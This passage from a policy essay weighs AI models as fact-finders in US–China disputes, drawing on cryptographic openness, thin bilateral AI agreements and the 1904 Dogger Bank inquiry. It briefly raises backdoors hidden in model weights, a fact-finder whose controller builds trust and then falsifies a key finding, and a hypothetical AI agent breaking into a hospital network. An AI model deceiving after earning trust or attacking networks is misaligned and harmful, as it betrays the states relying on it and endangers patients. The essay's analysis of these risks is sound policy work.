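Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they publish the design and keep only the key secret. Baker and colleagues similarly call for open-source hardware designs that experts have examined thoroughly. If a design has one serious flaw and each team that studies it has a 10% chance of finding it, two government teams have a 19% chance of finding it between them, and twenty independent teams have an 88% chance.

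Publication also gives both sides the same information. A party that wasn't allowed to see part of a design would suspect that its opponent had seen it.

The case for secrecy is that some of the teams will be hostile, and a government that finds a flaw may keep it for later use. The published attacks on sealed chips suggest that secrecy would do little to prevent this. The researchers needed only cheap equipment, so at least one intelligence agency could probably do the same. Without the publications, states might have gone on trusting those chips.

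Some things, such as the audit cases and the choice of model for a particular dispute, have to stay secret for a time. Whether to publish the weights is a harder question, because publishing them helps outside experts search for backdoors but also lets the parties rehearse against the model without limit.

Openness also has a commercial disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, though Anthropic responded with its own figures within two weeks.

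### What the United States and China had agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had expressed some shared aims on AI but had put very little in writing that an arbiter could apply. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit that month, the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

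Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

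An arbiter could do very little with Bessent's version, even if both governments put it in a treaty. It leaves unclear whether a human has taken part in each decision when an officer approves 200 targets an hour on an AI system's advice. The two governments would have to negotiate how long the officer must spend on each target, or what information he must see, and write that into the treaty. None of the reported terms provides for an inspector, an arbiter or a penalty.

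### Starting with findings of fact

Many governments would refuse to let any outsider, human or machine, make a binding decision about their security. Britain and France's 1903 arbitration treaty excluded disputes that affected their "vital interests", independence or honour. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, and rejected the 1986 judgment against it. China took no part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 award. The United States and China had both accepted treaties that provided for such rulings, though each argued that its dispute fell outside the tribunal's powers.

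Their reluctance fits the acceptance condition. When a state's survival is at stake, even a destructive fight may do little harm compared with losing, so c is small. With p = w = 0.5 and c = 0.02, the highest tolerable q is 4%, and no method of searching a model's weights comes close to showing that q is that low.

An AI could start by finding facts and leave the governments to decide what to do about them. Commissions of inquiry under the 1907 Hague convention already work this way. They report only on the facts, and the parties decide what follows. The convention recommends them for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests, but an earlier inquiry had succeeded in a much more dangerous dispute.

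In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, and many people in Britain called for war. The two governments instead put the matter to five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. (Britain and Russia had also asked the admirals who was to blame, so the inquiry went beyond bare facts.)

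The new US–China channel for AI incidents would be a natural place to try an AI fact-finder. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network, and China blames an American company's model. A fact-finder that both governments had tested could read the company's logs in confidence and report whether they matched the attack, didn't match it, or were too incomplete to tell. The company would keep its secrets, and neither government would have promised to act on the report.

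The answer to a narrow question can still have serious consequences. If a fact-finder reports that one state has exceeded a training limit, its rival may abandon the limit the same day, so control of the fact-finder would be valuable. Years of honest answers about minor incidents would offer little protection, because whoever controlled it could wait to falsify a finding that mattered. But a government can check a finding against its own intelligence before acting, and unlike the loser of a binding arbitration, it hasn't placed anything in escrow.
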